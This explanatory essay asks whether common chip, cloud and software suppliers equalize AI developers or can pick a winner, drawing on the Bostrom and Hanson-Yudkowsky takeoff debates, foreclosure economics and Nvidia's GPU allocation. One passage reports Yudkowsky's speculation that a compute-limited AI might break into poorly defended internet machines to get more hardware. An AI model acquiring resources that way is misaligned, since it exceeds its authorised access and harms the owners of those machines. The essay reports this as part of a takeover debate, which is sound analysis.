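# Common chip, cloud and software suppliers as equalizers among AI developers

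## The forecast of a decisive lead and the inputs AI developers buy

The companies that train the most capable AI models compete with one another but buy much of what they need from the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a small group of cloud companies houses and powers them. In an older forecast, one AI project would get so far ahead that nobody could catch it. Shared suppliers might act as equalizers and work against such a decisive lead by offering every rival the same inputs at about the same quality, price and time, but they might also be able to pick a winner.

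A forecast that one project would pull away from the others has to assume some source for that project's computers, software and ideas.

### Bostrom's leading project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the forecast its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for one project to achieve "complete world domination". He thought the odds of a project gaining such a lead depend heavily on the speed of the "takeoff", the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project probably finishes before the second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets an overwhelming lead.

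Bostrom wrote the speed as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it ("optimization power"), and R is how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). The effort has three parts:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

Suppliers belong in the last term, which covers the semiconductor industry, the wider field of computer science and everything else the project uses but did not make. At first the system contributes almost nothing to its own improvement. Later it may reach what Bostrom called the crossover, where O(system) exceeds the other two terms combined, and from then on it mostly improves itself.

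Bostrom expected computing power to be fairly easy to get. Twice the money would buy twice the computers, and cloud services would let a project grow without waiting for machines to arrive, though a secretive project might prefer its own. A system that ran on a single PC could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars. Over a longer period, a surge in demand would raise prices and then lead companies to build new chip factories. In this part of the argument, Bostrom did not dwell on the possibility of suppliers rationing their products or favoring some customers. He did allow that the first human-level system might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. AI development has turned out to be much closer to that scenario.

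Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, noticed an awkward consequence of the equation: if most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as fast. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same group, says that a promising project will attract more effort, but doubts that this would bring it close to matching the whole world in producing its inputs.

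Someone in Grace's group estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. That seems right, since the team would produce $10 trillion in a world that then produced close to $80 trillion a year. Christiano thought a lead was more realistic if the resources that matter changed abruptly. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became most of the world's wealth, a firm that had held one ten-thousandth of that wealth might end up with nine tenths. He thought this was not very likely, partly because it would have to take other people by surprise.

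### The 2008 debate over inputs

The economist Robin Hanson made the point about inputs six years before Bostrom's book, in a series of posts debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson asked what determines whether the best firm in an industry is better than the second best by a lot or by a little, and listed about fifteen factors. One was interdependence. When firms need inputs from each other, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers, which narrows the gap between competitors. He also listed shared standards and information leaks, which narrow the gap, and unequal resources, which widen it.

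In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists keep imagining parts of the economy that depend very little on the rest, even though the worldwide division of labor made people rich. For one project to take off alone, progress in its field must depend only on advances in that field, and a small group must be able to keep producing those advances.

Hanson's test case in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, about as close as anyone had come to a self-improving project. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which no small team can supply by itself.

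Hanson's argument about firms that buy from each other needs some adjusting for AI developers, which more often buy from a third company. When the leading developer spends more on chips, the money helps Nvidia design a better chip, which the runner-up can also buy. The leader in effect pays for part of its rival's progress, but only while the supplier keeps selling to both.

Yudkowsky conceded that reliance on outside suppliers limits how much a company gains from improving its own work. If a company creates 1% of the progress it uses, he observed, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds it up by only 0.5%. In general, the gain is s × g, where s is the share of progress made in-house and g is the in-house improvement. In *Total Nano Domination*, one of his posts from the debate, he noted that Engelbart still had to get chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and could not improve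 either. He also guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories.

Yudkowsky replied that AI could change s. A system able to do AI research would take over the work that improves it, and each gain would contribute to the next without passing through a market. With s at 80%, the same 50% improvement is worth 40%. Small leads would compound before anyone else could buy or copy what produced them. I think most of the disagreement can be read as one about s. Hanson expected it to stay small for any single project, while Yudkowsky expected it to jump.

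Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay in one place for two reasons. First, AI projects of the time had such different designs that knowledge learned by one, or an improvement to its code, would rarely work in another. Second, hardware would not hold a project back. He suspected that a desktop computer could run a mind of roughly human ability, and a system that needed more computing power could break into poorly defended machines on the Internet or rent more cloud capacity. Hanson answered that if developers kept to common standards and improved mainly by accumulating shared content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but it was hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others.

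The claim about hardware now looks weak, since a frontier developer (one training models at or near the best available capability) needs tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. The claim about incompatible designs also looks weaker, because most developers train variants of one kind of neural network, the transformer. But the argument for internal gains doesn't depend on either claim. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months through better software alone, using a fixed stock of computing power. Forethought lists that fixed stock as one of two major obstacles. If this obstacle is real, the amount of hardware each project already has when the process begins matters a good deal.

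A slower takeoff would not necessarily prevent one developer from gaining a decisive lead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues against the view that trade and stolen technology will always keep some rivals only slightly behind.

It is also unclear whether a narrow gap between developers is good. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), warned that sharing code and research could tighten the race to the point where no developer could win while using a safety method that slowed its work or reduced performance. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hanson that AIs might keep pace with each other and still leave humans behind.

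### One training run, traced back

For example, a developer that owns no chips might train a large model over three months on rented Nvidia GPUs, graphics processors that Nvidia adapted for AI work.

An AI developer's researchers write the model in PyTorch or JAX, the two leading software frameworks for turning a description of a neural network into instructions for a chip. PyTorch began at Meta and JAX at Google, and both are free. AI companies have long given such tools away. Bostrom noted in 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all released AI platforms under open-source licenses. The framework runs on top of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which is also free to use but is built for Nvidia's chips.

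The developer has the most choice in whose data center houses the GPUs. It can rent from a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google), from Oracle, or from a "neocloud" such as CoreWeave or Lambda, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Perhaps a dozen companies could host a sizable training run, and far fewer could host the largest.

About four credible companies outside China design AI chips. Nvidia is the biggest. Google has its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, and AMD sells GPUs that compete directly with Nvidia's. Their chips are not quite interchangeable, because a developer that switches has to rework some of its software.

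A processor of this kind needs very fast memory beside it. Three companies make that memory in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit. Most AI chips use TSMC's version, called CoWoS, which has repeatedly been the bottleneck in production.

Nvidia has no chip factories. Its leading AI chips are made by TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips for others. Google, Amazon and AMD also rely on TSMC. Samsung and Intel run advanced foundries too, but they have had much less of this business. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay on chip factories, called the industry extremely centralized and described its most advanced plants as expensive and vulnerable to states.

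Most of these inputs come from a common supplier, meaning one seller with many buyers, and are not commodities. Commodities such as wheat are interchangeable and have many sellers, so a buyer turned away by one seller can get the same thing from another. Both arrangements can put rivals on an equal footing, but a commodity market does so without anyone deciding to, whereas equality through a common supplier lasts only as long as that supplier is willing and free to serve everyone on similar terms. Memory, with three makers, falls somewhere between the two. Rented computing looks more like a commodity, at least for smaller jobs.

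Counting sellers at each layer also overstates how much choice developers have. Nearly all of the dozen or so clouds they can choose from offer Nvidia chips, and a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's still depends on TSMC.

### The same chip, in different amounts

Suppose two labs can buy the same chip on the same day for $30,000. One has $300 million to spend and buys 10,000. The other has $3 billion and buys 100,000. Their access is equal and their quantities differ by a factor of ten. The compute that goes into a training run, counted in operations, is roughly

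C = N × p × u × t

where N is the number of chips, p the operations each can perform per second, u the fraction of that speed the lab actually achieves, and t the length of the run in seconds. With p at 10^15, u at 40% and a run of 90 days, the smaller lab gets about 3 × 10^25 operations and the larger about 3 × 10^26. A supplier that treats both labs alike has equalized p and the price. It has done nothing about N.

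Access still matters a lot. A lab that cannot buy the current chip must use an older one or drop out. But ten times the compute need not mean ten times the progress. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that, for an AI of middling design, a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power might bring only a tenfold increase in the speed of improvement. If that relation held as a power law throughout, a lab with ten times the compute would improve its AI only about 1.8 times as fast. The figure is only an illustration of how a large gap in chips could lead to a much smaller gap in results.

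The smaller gap can still grow if the leader earns more from its better results and spends the money on more chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a report from RAND, the American research institute, acknowledges that past technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. The report warns that a loop of capability, deployment and reinvestment could instead widen an early lead in AI. Equal access would not break that loop, because a supplier that sells to everyone at one price will also sell the leader as much as the leader can afford. When chips are scarce, though, the supplier has to choose who gets them, and may not choose on money alone.

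## What a supplier gains and loses by favoring one developer

A supplier that turns away a paying customer loses the sale, so it needs something in return. Economists study this problem as foreclosure, which *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines as a firm's use of its power over one product to restrict output in another market. A chip supplier could foreclose a developer by refusing to sell to it, or partially foreclose it by selling to it later or on worse terms than to a rival.

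### Why exclusion seldom pays

In 1922 the US Supreme Court struck down a contract under which a Boston store could sell only one company's dress patterns. The judges feared that such contracts would give the company a local monopoly in hundreds of small towns. *Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) quotes a 1978 reply by the legal scholar Robert Bork, who called this kind of reasoning "the error of double counting". He argued that the company could already charge the store the full value of its patterns, so to get exclusivity as well it would, in effect, have to charge less.

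Posner (1979), in *The Chicago School of Antitrust Analysis*, traced this way of thinking to the economist Aaron Director, who taught at the University of Chicago in the 1950s. In one of Posner's examples, a company sells a patented copying machine and requires customers to buy its ink at an inflated price. Customers care about the total price of a copy, so if the machine already sells at the most profitable price, more expensive ink only drives them away. Machine and ink are complements, products that people use together, and a seller of one wants the other to be cheap.

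A chip's complements include electricity, data centers, software and the developer's work in turning computing into something people will pay for. Suppose a chip costs 40 to make and provides one unit of AI service, and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P. If developers compete so hard that they add nothing to the price of the chip, the supplier does best to charge 70. It sells 30 chips at a profit of 30 each and earns 900. If there were only one developer, the supplier would still charge 70, but the developer would add a margin of 15 and resell at 85. Customers would then buy only 15 units, and the supplier would earn 450.

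Competition among buyers also helps the supplier in negotiations, since the supplier can threaten to sell to someone else. And developers may serve different customers, in which case losing one developer shrinks the whole market.

### Why it sometimes does

The Chicago argument assumes that a monopolist can collect its full profit without excluding anyone. In *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990), Hart and Tirole showed that a monopolist may be unable to do this if it negotiates privately with each buyer.

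With the same chip and two developers, the supplier would like to sell each developer 15 chips at 70. But once one has signed, the supplier and the other developer can make more money together by agreeing on 22.5 chips. That lowers the price of the service to 62.50, and the developer that signed first loses about 112. Developers can foresee this, so neither will pay 70. In equilibrium, each buys 20 chips, the price is 60, and the supplier earns 800 instead of 900. With ten developers it would earn only about 300. A supplier that makes secret deals can therefore earn less when more buyers compete, whereas a supplier that posts one price for everybody wants as many competing buyers as possible.

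The supplier can solve this problem by owning one of the developers. Every chip it sells to the other developer then reduces its own profit, so it sells 30 chips to its subsidiary and none to the outsider, and its profit returns to 900. An exclusive contract might have the same effect, but the favored developer would have to check where the supplier's other chips went, including any that third parties resold. Courts might also refuse to enforce the contract.

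A complete refusal to sell makes sense only if the outsider has no other supplier. If a second supplier sells a somewhat worse chip, Hart and Tirole's integrated company keeps selling to the outsider, at a price just below what the alternative would cost. Google, Amazon and AMD all offer AI chips, so Nvidia would be more likely to give a disfavored developer worse terms than to refuse to sell to it.

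Hart and Tirole also considered a shortage, which is closer to the recent market for AI chips. In a shortage, the supplier sells everything it can make with or without an alliance, and the alliance only determines who gets the chips. The supplier therefore loses very little at the time by favoring one developer, because someone else buys the chips it refuses to sell to that developer's rival. If the rival dropped out, the second chip supplier would have only one possible customer left, so it may rescue the rival by forming an alliance with it. The industry could end up as competing pairs of suppliers and developers.

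An exclusive deal may instead be aimed at a competing supplier. In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton analyzed contracts under which the buyer pays a penalty for switching sellers. A newcomer has to undercut the existing seller by at least the amount of the penalty.

Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 8*, give a numerical example. The product is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the existing seller 0.50 to make, while the newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without a contract, the newcomer wins the sale whenever its cost is below 0.50. The buyer and the existing seller do best with a contract penalty that makes the newcomer sell at 0.25. The penalty raises their combined expected gain from 0.50 to about 0.56 and halves the newcomer's chance of making the sale. Bork was right that the buyer would want compensation for its loyalty,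 but in this case the newcomer pays for it by selling at a lower price.

In the doctoral thesis *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*, which includes a chapter written with Aghion, Bolton (1986) found that such contracts keep out some newcomers but never all of them. Georgiadis adds that the effect disappears if the buyer and the existing seller can renegotiate at no cost after the newcomer makes its offer.

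A seller can also exploit a newcomer's need for a minimum number of customers, which anyone designing an AI chip has. In another of Georgiadis's examples, there are three buyers and the newcomer needs two of them. Keeping it out earns the existing seller 9 per buyer and costs each buyer 12. With a single buyer, exclusion would lose money because the seller would have to pay 12 to earn 9. With three, the seller can pay two of them 12 each and still collect 9 from each of the three, for a profit of 27 − 24 = 3. The third buyer pays the monopoly price without compensation.

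Sometimes a buyer pressures a supplier to favor it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a company benefits when its rivals' costs rise, even if they all stay in business, because they produce less and the company can then raise its price or take some of their customers. One way to raise rivals' costs is to induce suppliers to discriminate against them. This is profitable if the company's price can rise by more than its own average cost. So a developer might overpay to reserve most of next year's chips and still benefit, provided the resulting shortage hurt its rivals more.

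*Exclusion and Antitrust* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1987) gives an example from aluminum, another industry that depends on electricity. In 1914, Alcoa allegedly signed contracts that required power companies to withhold electricity from its rivals. Alcoa didn't buy any power under these contracts.

### Two developers or one

These arguments conflict, and which one prevails depends on how much the developers earn in total and what share the supplier takes. Suppose two developers earn a combined 80 before paying for chips, and chips cost nothing to make. The supplier can play the developers off against each other, so it takes 70%, or 56, and each developer keeps 12. If the supplier sells to only one, that developer no longer has to compete on price and earns 100. But the supplier now has no other customer, so it takes only 40%, or 40.

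Exclusivity costs the supplier 16. It would break even only if it could take 56% from the lone buyer.

A stake in the favored developer changes the sum. If the supplier owns a share e of it, the supplier also gets that share of what the developer keeps, which is 12 with competition and 60 without. Exclusivity then pays if

40 + 60e > 56 + 12e

or e > 1/3. If the supplier owns the same share of both developers, it gives up income from the excluded one as well, and the threshold rises.

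| Supplier's stake | Earnings from selling to both | Earnings from selling to one | Exclusivity pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 40 | Never, at these numbers |
| Share e of the favored developer | 56 + 12e | 40 + 60e | e > 1/3 |
| Share e of each developer | 56 + 24e | 40 + 60e | e > 4/9 |

Nvidia, which has small stakes in several competing developers, is closest to the last row and well below its threshold.

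The result depends heavily on the bargaining shares. If the supplier got half of the survivor's earnings instead of 40%, exclusivity would cost it only 6, and a stake of about 16% in the favored developer would be enough to reverse the result. Economic theory doesn't give a firm figure for these shares. In *Exclusive Contracts and Bargaining Power*, Kitamura, Matsushima and Sato found that simply adding bargaining to the Chicago model can make exclusion profitable.

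The stake the supplier needs also depends on the surviving developer's earnings. If they stayed at 80 because some of the excluded developer's customers went without, the supplier would need a stake of two thirds to favor exclusivity. If they rose above 140, it would favor exclusivity with no stake.

The example also assumes no payment in advance, which may be its most important assumption. The favored developer gains 48 from exclusivity (60 instead of 12) and the supplier loses 16, so any payment between 16 and 48 leaves both better off. Bernheim and Whinston's general rule is that the parties settle on whichever arrangement gives them the most in total, and exclusivity gives them 100 rather than 80. But as Hart and Tirole pointed out, the supplier could take the payment and then make another 16 by selling to the second developer anyway. The favored developer therefore has good reason not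 to pay without an enforceable promise. If the supplier owns more than a third of the favored developer, no such promise is needed, because its share of the developer's gain exceeds the 16 it loses. Hart and Tirole likewise treat full ownership as a form of profit sharing, though they warn that an independent company can hide some of the profit it is supposed to share.

The example also leaves out later effects. An excluded developer with money would take its orders to another chip designer and help pay for a better alternative, and other customers might worry that they would be excluded next. Rey and Tirole use this reasoning to explain why AT&T announced in 1995 that it would split off its equipment business. Regional telephone companies were major customers of that business and were about to compete with AT&T in telephone service. They had reason to fear that the business would favor AT&T,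 and might have bought their equipment elsewhere. Splitting it off could therefore have been more profitable for AT&T, even if AT&T could have gained from favoritism.

### The forms favor can take

Outright refusal is the crudest way to favor somebody else, and the easiest to notice. There are quieter ones.

| Form | What the favored developer gets | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | More chips for the same money | Little, since large buyers negotiate in private |
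| Earlier delivery | More months of use | Their own delivery dates, but seldom anyone else's |
| Early access to a new chip | Faster hardware and a head start in adapting to it | A good deal once the developer announces it, little before |
| Engineering help | More of the chip's theoretical speed in practice | Almost nothing |
| Credit or guarantees | Larger orders than its own cash would allow | The biggest deals, through securities filings |
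| Contract terms | Priority, exclusivity or freedom to cancel | Little, unless a filing, lawsuit or regulator reveals them |

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, examines Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The partnerships included discounted computing, exclusivity rights and joint work on chips suited to the developer's models, and some allowed the companies to place engineers in each other's offices. The staff worried that a cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing, but took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. They learned many of the details only by using the agency's power to demand documents, which suggests that a rival could find out little about the deals.

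A late delivery can do as much damage as a high price. Suppose two developers order the same number of chips at the same price, but one gets them three months after the other. In the year after the first delivery, the developer that waited gets 75% as much computing as the other. Paying a third more per chip on a fixed budget would have the same effect. A supplier can blame a three-month delay on a factory, but a price gap that large would be hard to explain if it came out.

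A supplier can also favor one customer through a rule that applies to everyone. Rey and Tirole mention rebates that depend on how fast a customer's purchases grow. Any customer may earn them, but the supplier can set the scale to suit one in particular.

### What the law forbids

American law leaves suppliers mostly free to choose their customers. The Supreme Court recognized this freedom in 1919, in *United States v. Colgate*, for companies that are not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. It has made exceptions. In 1912 it ruled against a group of railroads that controlled a key bridge at St. Louis and shut out competitors. In 1973 it held that an electric company, Otter Tail, had to supply power to others. In 1985 it ruled against a ski company in Aspen, Colorado, that owned three of the area's four mountains and stopped offering a joint pass with the fourth. But in 2004, in *Verizon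 v. Trinko*, the Court placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law covers.

In these cases the company had refused to deal with its own competitors. A chip designer that turned away one developer and served another would be harder to challenge, unless it also sold AI models in competition with the developer it refused. Google is therefore more open to such a challenge than Nvidia.

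Agreements carry more legal risk than refusals. A contract between a developer and a supplier to keep supplies from a rival would resemble what Alcoa allegedly did. Even so, most exclusive contracts are legal. Jacobson (2002), in *Exclusive Dealing, "Foreclosure"*, found that courts increasingly asked whether a contract added to the seller's market power, not just how many customers it tied up. They repeatedly upheld contracts that were unlikely to raise prices or reduce output.

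The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 bars a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods where this may harm competition, but allows differences that reflect lower costs or match a competitor's offer. Congress passed it partly out of concern that independent shops could not compete with chains that bought their supplies more cheaply. The Act covers goods and not services, so it probably doesn't reach rented computing. It also covers only completed sales, so a developer that couldn't buy at all has no claim under it, and it doesn't require a seller to give two buyers the same quantity. Federal agencies have seldom enforced it since the 1970s.

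Equal-price rules can also backfire. Rey and Tirole argue that such rules help a monopolist, because a supplier that must charge everyone the same price can no longer undercut its earlier customers by secretly offering others a better deal. In the chip example, such a rule could take the supplier from 800 back to 900. Regulators sometimes set quantities instead. After a contract gave the British and French national railways all of the Channel Tunnel's capacity, the European Commission asked that a quarter of each company's share go to new entrants. No comparable order governs the sale of AI chips in the United States.

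The most direct rule against favoritism in AI hardware comes from China's approval of Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox. Nvidia paid about $7 billion for the company, an Israeli maker of the networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work together. The European Commission cleared the purchase in December 2019 (*Case M.9424*, 2019). China's market regulator approved it in April 2020 with seven conditions, two of them secret. The five public ones cover bundling, supply, compatibility with other companies' products, open-source software and information protection, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*, reports that Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms.

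The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had not complied with the conditions (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). According to Stan, Nvidia has said in filings that the regulator's complaint is about how Nvidia followed US export controls, which allow it to offer Chinese customers only weaker chips. If so, Nvidia could not have satisfied both governments. As of early December 2026, the regulator had not published a final decision. Nvidia has been free since April 2026 to ask for the conditions to end, but they remain binding until the regulator removes them.

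## How Nvidia shared out scarce GPUs among rival buyers

From early 2023 to late 2026, Nvidia usually had more orders for its best AI chips than it could fill, so it could have favored some customers at little cost to itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, says the company doesn't do that.

### A shortage that kept coming back

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a rush for the H100, then Nvidia's best GPU. In 2023 many buyers waited most of a year for them. By February 2024 Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than tripled to $22 billion, and it still had to choose among what Fortune (2024) called "desperate customers". Huang told analysts that month that Nvidia tried to allocate its chips fairly.

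Waits then got shorter, so favored treatment from Nvidia no longer gave a company much of an advantage. Dell, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, cut its delivery times to 8 to 12 weeks, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's AI GPU Shortage Is Finally Over As Supply Steadies*. Some people in the industry thought Dell was winning customers from Supermicro because Nvidia gave it more chips. SemiAnalysis' *How Dell is beating Supermicro* rejects this explanation because a buyer could get a GPU server from either company at about the same time.

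The next generation of chips, Blackwell, brought the shortage back. By late 2024, Nvidia had already sold the next twelve months of production, according to eWeek's *NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chip Shortage*. Martin (2026) reported in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that memory was the worst bottleneck by 2026, and that resellers of Nvidia's systems sometimes waited as long as a year for them.

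### First in, first out

Huang explained how Nvidia decides who gets its chips in Patel's *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview from April 2026. The procedure has five parts:

1. Nvidia and the customer work out a forecast well in advance, because both chips and data centers take a long time to build.
2. The customer places a purchase order. Until it does, it gets nothing.
3. Nvidia fills orders in the sequence in which they arrived.
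4. If a customer's data center isn't ready, or lacks some component, Nvidia may serve another customer first. Huang described this as a way to keep Nvidia's own production moving.
5. The price stays where Nvidia quoted it. Nvidia doesn't raise it when demand goes up, and Huang said it never sells to the highest bidder.

Huang explained the last point in terms of reputation, saying that customers can plan around a supplier that keeps to its prices. He also disputed a well-known story about a dinner with Elon Musk and Oracle's Larry Ellison. Ellison told investors in 2024 that he and Musk had spent the meal begging Huang for GPUs. Huang confirmed the dinner but denied the begging, and said they "just had to place an order".

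The fixed price makes a place in the queue valuable. Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip, and a buyer near the back of the queue would pay $45,000. Every chip delivered at the lower price is worth $15,000 more than the customer paid, so an allocation of 100,000 chips is worth an extra $1.5 billion. In an auction, Nvidia would collect that money, and the chips would go to the developers with the most to spend. A queue prevents the richest developer from outbidding everyone else, which should help keep developers' leads narrow.

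But it doesn't prevent the richest developer from ordering first. A company with plenty of cash or credit can commit a year in advance to buying billions of dollars of chips, while a startup may have to raise the money first and by then be behind a very large order. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 chips at the start of each quarter. One developer orders 300,000 in December, and another orders 100,000 a few weeks later. The table is in chip-quarters, meaning one chip in use for one quarter, and covers the following year.

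| How Nvidia fills the orders | First developer | Second developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly in order of arrival | 900,000 | 100,000 | 9 to 1 |
| In proportion to the size of each order | 750,000 | 250,000 | 3 to 1 |
| In order of arrival, but the first developer can house only 50,000 a quarter until July | 650,000 | 350,000 | 1.9 to 1 |

In every case, both developers pay the same price and have all their chips by the end of the year. But under strict first in, first out, being a few weeks late sets the second developer back nine months and turns a threefold difference in orders into a ninefold difference in computing over the year. Adjusting for readiness has a large effect in the other direction. If Nvidia decides that the first developer's building is only half ready, the second developer gets three and a half times as much computing as it would have otherwise.

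Much depends on who judges a buyer's readiness and how. Huang said "we might decide to serve another customer first", which leaves the decision to Nvidia. In October 2026 the analyst Nick Patience asked Huang in Berlin whether Nvidia would help with Europe's energy problems. Huang replied that because Nvidia's systems are the same everywhere, computing meant for a delayed site goes elsewhere. This practice is efficient, but it favors developers and countries that can get power and permits quickly.

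Customers can also influence the order of deliveries. In June 2024 CNBC published internal Nvidia emails from the previous December, in which employees discussed Musk's instruction to send 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to X, his social media company. Musk controlled both companies' places in the queue and swapped them. He replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on.

It isn't clear how strictly Nvidia applies the readiness test. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company risked having chips in inventory that it lacked the power to plug in. Zitron (2026) estimated in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that customers had at least $200 billion of GPUs sitting in warehouses. Zitron is a persistent critic of the AI industry, and this is one person's estimate. But if it is even roughly right, Nvidia shipped many chips to buyers who could not use them yet while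 others waited.

The promise about prices also has limits, since it covers a price Nvidia has already quoted but not the next quote. Many customers also buy complete servers from companies such as Dell, whose prices Nvidia doesn't set. Liu reported in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that those prices rose quickly in 2026 because of the cost of memory. Some of the resellers Martin spoke to expected Nvidia to raise its own prices.

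### Who got how many

Huang told Patel that a customer can buy a single graphics card or $100 billion worth of equipment. That is mostly true of access outside China, but the quantities were very uneven. The market research firm Omdia estimated how many of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, went to the largest American buyers. Its 2023 figures cover the H100, and its 2024 figures cover the whole family.

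| Buyer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 |

Microsoft received about three times as many GPUs as Google in both 2023 and 2024. Meta matched Microsoft in 2023 but received less than half as many in 2024. Among smaller buyers in 2023, Omdia estimated that Oracle received 50,000, CoreWeave 40,000, Lambda 20,000 and Tesla 15,000.

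These gaps don't directly match the gaps between AI developers, because Microsoft was buying largely for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google rented computing to Anthropic as well as using it themselves. Google also deployed about 1.5 million of its own chips in 2024, according to Omdia's estimate. Counting only GPUs would wrongly make Google look like a minor competitor in AI.

The figures also don't show that Nvidia favored Microsoft, which may simply have ordered more, and earlier. To detect favoritism, an outsider would need the date and size of every order and the date of every delivery, none of which Nvidia publishes. Omdia's figures show three-to-one differences among some of the richest companies in the world despite equal access, but not how much of the difference Nvidia caused.

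Nvidia's newer accounts divide sales by type of buyer. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, gives $60.1 billion in data-center revenue from hyperscalers for the quarter ending in October 2026. The other $47.5 billion, up 195% from a year earlier, came from a category that combines AI clouds with industrial and enterprise customers. The growth rates imply that this category's share of data-center revenue rose from about 31% to 44% over the year. Chips were therefore spreading beyond the largest clouds, though many of the chips in smaller clouds serve the same few AI developers.

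Chip counts also leave out the engineering help that Nvidia provides with its chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia assigns an "insane" number of engineers to AI labs, and that their work often makes a lab's software run twice as fast. That speedup is worth as much as doubling the lab's number of chips. Huang didn't describe a queue for the engineers.

### Signs of discretion

CoreWeave's share is the main reason to doubt that Nvidia simply fills orders in the sequence it receives them. CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 was about $230 million, while Amazon's cloud business took in roughly $90 billion, yet by Omdia's figures CoreWeave got four H100s for every five that went to Amazon. Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave that spring, and CoreWeave, unlike Amazon and Google, was not designing a chip to compete with Nvidia's.

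Patel suggested to Huang that Nvidia divides up scarce chips to keep companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda in business. Huang said the premise was wrong and described the procedure above. But earlier in the interview he had said that without Nvidia's support, CoreWeave would not exist and two other neoclouds, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are. When Patel asked how these statements fit together, Huang said that such companies come to Nvidia with a plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia invests if they need money to get started.

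Huang's answer could be consistent with a real queue. CoreWeave invested in GPUs early and could fit out buildings fast, so it may have done well under the published rule. But it could afford to order early partly because Nvidia had helped to finance it. Nvidia could therefore influence the order of the queue without breaking the rule, by choosing which buyers to fund.

The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has always closely watched how the company divides its chips among cloud customers. His involvement suggests that Nvidia doesn't allocate chips solely in the order that customers request them.

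Some reports also suggest that buyers feared retaliation from Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, the two companies tell Huang about their own AI chips before announcing them because they don't want to surprise a supplier they depend on. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip startup Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2024 that customers were afraid to be seen meeting with Groq in case Nvidia delayed their orders. Ross was selling a competing product, so he had a reason to spread the story. Nvidia later licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross.

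Huang told Patel he was "not offended" when customers try other chips, and that they find out how good Nvidia's chips are. Nvidia also depends on the customers it is supposedly threatening, since hyperscalers still bring in more than half of its data-center revenue.

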